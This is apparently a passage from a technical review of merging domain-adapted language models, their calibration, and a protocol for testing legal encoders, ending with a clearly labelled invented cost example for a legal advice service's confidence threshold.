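Merging an adapted model with its original seems to work best after heavy training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London adapted Qwen3.5, a general model with 397 billion parameters, for legal, tax and news work. They trained it on roughly equal parts company documents, artificial text based on those documents, and general text. Lower learning rates, shorter training and updates to fewer parameters each weakened the specialist gains about as much as they reduced forgetting. Long training at a high learning rate, followed by a merge that kept only a small part of the adapted weights, did better on both specialist and general tests. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes merging medical models with their original versions to restore the ability to follow instructions.

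### Merging and calibration

None of these studies of specialist training reports calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured it in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, but they merged a pre-trained model with its instruction-tuned version rather than a general model with a specialist one. On a set of reasoning tasks, a Llama 3.1 8B merge weighted 90% towards the tuned model scored 51.0% with an ECE of 0.074, while the tuned model scored 50.7% with an ECE of 0.198. On difficult science questions, a 70% merge was 3.9 points more accurate than the tuned model, and its ECE was 0.065 rather than 0.320. Hu and colleagues caution that merging back towards the pre-trained model also made harmful output more likely.

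The only study of an encoder is less encouraging. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, trained several specialist versions of a classifier based on ModernBERT and merged them in various ways. They reused an existing fine-tuned model's temperature for every merged model. A temperature fitted to one set of weights may not suit another, so a merged encoder should have a new one fitted.

Retraining was more accurate than merging. An average of four specialists kept 52% of their gains on their special skills, whereas a single model trained on all the examples achieved 116% to 120% of those gains, beating the specialists. The test data were artificial and mostly of the same kinds as the training data. Training one of these models takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics card, so merging saves little. The case for merging is stronger for very large models, which are expensive to retrain.

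### A test protocol

A developer can't tell from published results which encoder will be reliable on a particular service's questions, so they should compare at least three: a general encoder, a broad legal one, and a narrow legal one pre-trained on the target court's documents. The domain specificity score can help them choose which existing legal encoders to include.

1. Start all three from the same general encoder and keep its vocabulary. Give the general one the same number of extra steps on general text, so that extra training alone cannot explain a difference. Remove the test documents from every corpus, along with any judgments that discuss them.
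2. Collect three test sets: recent documents from the court or source that the narrow corpus covers, documents from another jurisdiction, and questions in lay language. Use the same labels for all three, or the scores will not be comparable.
3. Search the same range of fine-tuning settings for each encoder, then train each one at least five times from different random starting points. Report the average and the spread.
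4. Fit the temperature on labelled examples of the familiar kind that played no part in training or in choosing the settings. Apply this temperature to all three test sets, since a service rarely has labels for unfamiliar text in advance.
5. For each test set, report macro-F1, ECE before and after temperature scaling, and the error rate when the model answers a fixed share of cases, such as the 70% with the highest confidence.

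If the error rate at fixed coverage is high, temperature scaling will not help, but Monte Carlo dropout might. Developers should calculate ECE separately for each label, using the same bins for every encoder.

The test sets also need to be large enough to give precise estimates. If a model gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. With 200 cases, it is about 3 points. ECE is noisy too. On 1,000 cases in 15 bins of equal size, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. Khan and colleagues reduce this noise by comparing models on the same test items and repeatedly resampling those items to see how much the difference varies.

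If the encoders rank differently on the three test sets, the developer should weight each result by the share of that kind of text the service will receive. A narrow encoder that ranks first on judgments is a poor choice for a service whose users mostly write in everyday English.

### An invented example: 1,000 questions to an advice service

Suppose a legal advice service receives 1,000 questions and uses a classifier to decide whether each one involves an urgent deadline. The service accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 and has a lawyer check the rest. That threshold makes sense if an unnoticed error costs ten times as much as a check.

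The classifier gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. It is right on 95% of 500 easy questions, 75% of 300 harder ones and 50% of the last 200. If it is well calibrated, its confidence in these groups is 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50. The service accepts the 500 easy answers without checking them, and 25 of them are wrong.

If the classifier is overconfident, with confidences of 0.999, 0.94 and 0.50 in the three groups, it still gives the same answers and ranks the questions in the same order. But the service now accepts 800 answers, 100 of them wrong, while the confidence scores imply only about 18 errors.

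The table adds two other classifiers with the same accuracy. One is underconfident, with confidences of 0.81, 0.63 and 0.50 in the three groups, and the other gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Cost is measured in lawyers' checks, and each error that passes counts as ten checks. The final column shows the result if the service stops using the threshold and has lawyers read the 500 questions with the lowest confidence.

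| Classifier | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions checked | Total cost | Wrong answers accepted if lawyers read 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 500 | 25 | 500 | 750 | 25 |
| Overconfident | 800 | 100 | 200 | 1,200 | 25 |
| Underconfident | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The overconfident classifier costs more than having lawyers check everything. A temperature of 2.5 would correct it exactly, and 0.5 would correct the underconfident one, so both would match the first row. No temperature can help the last classifier, because its confidence is the same for every question.

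The service could discover the overconfidence by having a lawyer check 100 randomly chosen accepted answers. About 12 would be wrong, compared with the roughly two expected from the confidence scores.
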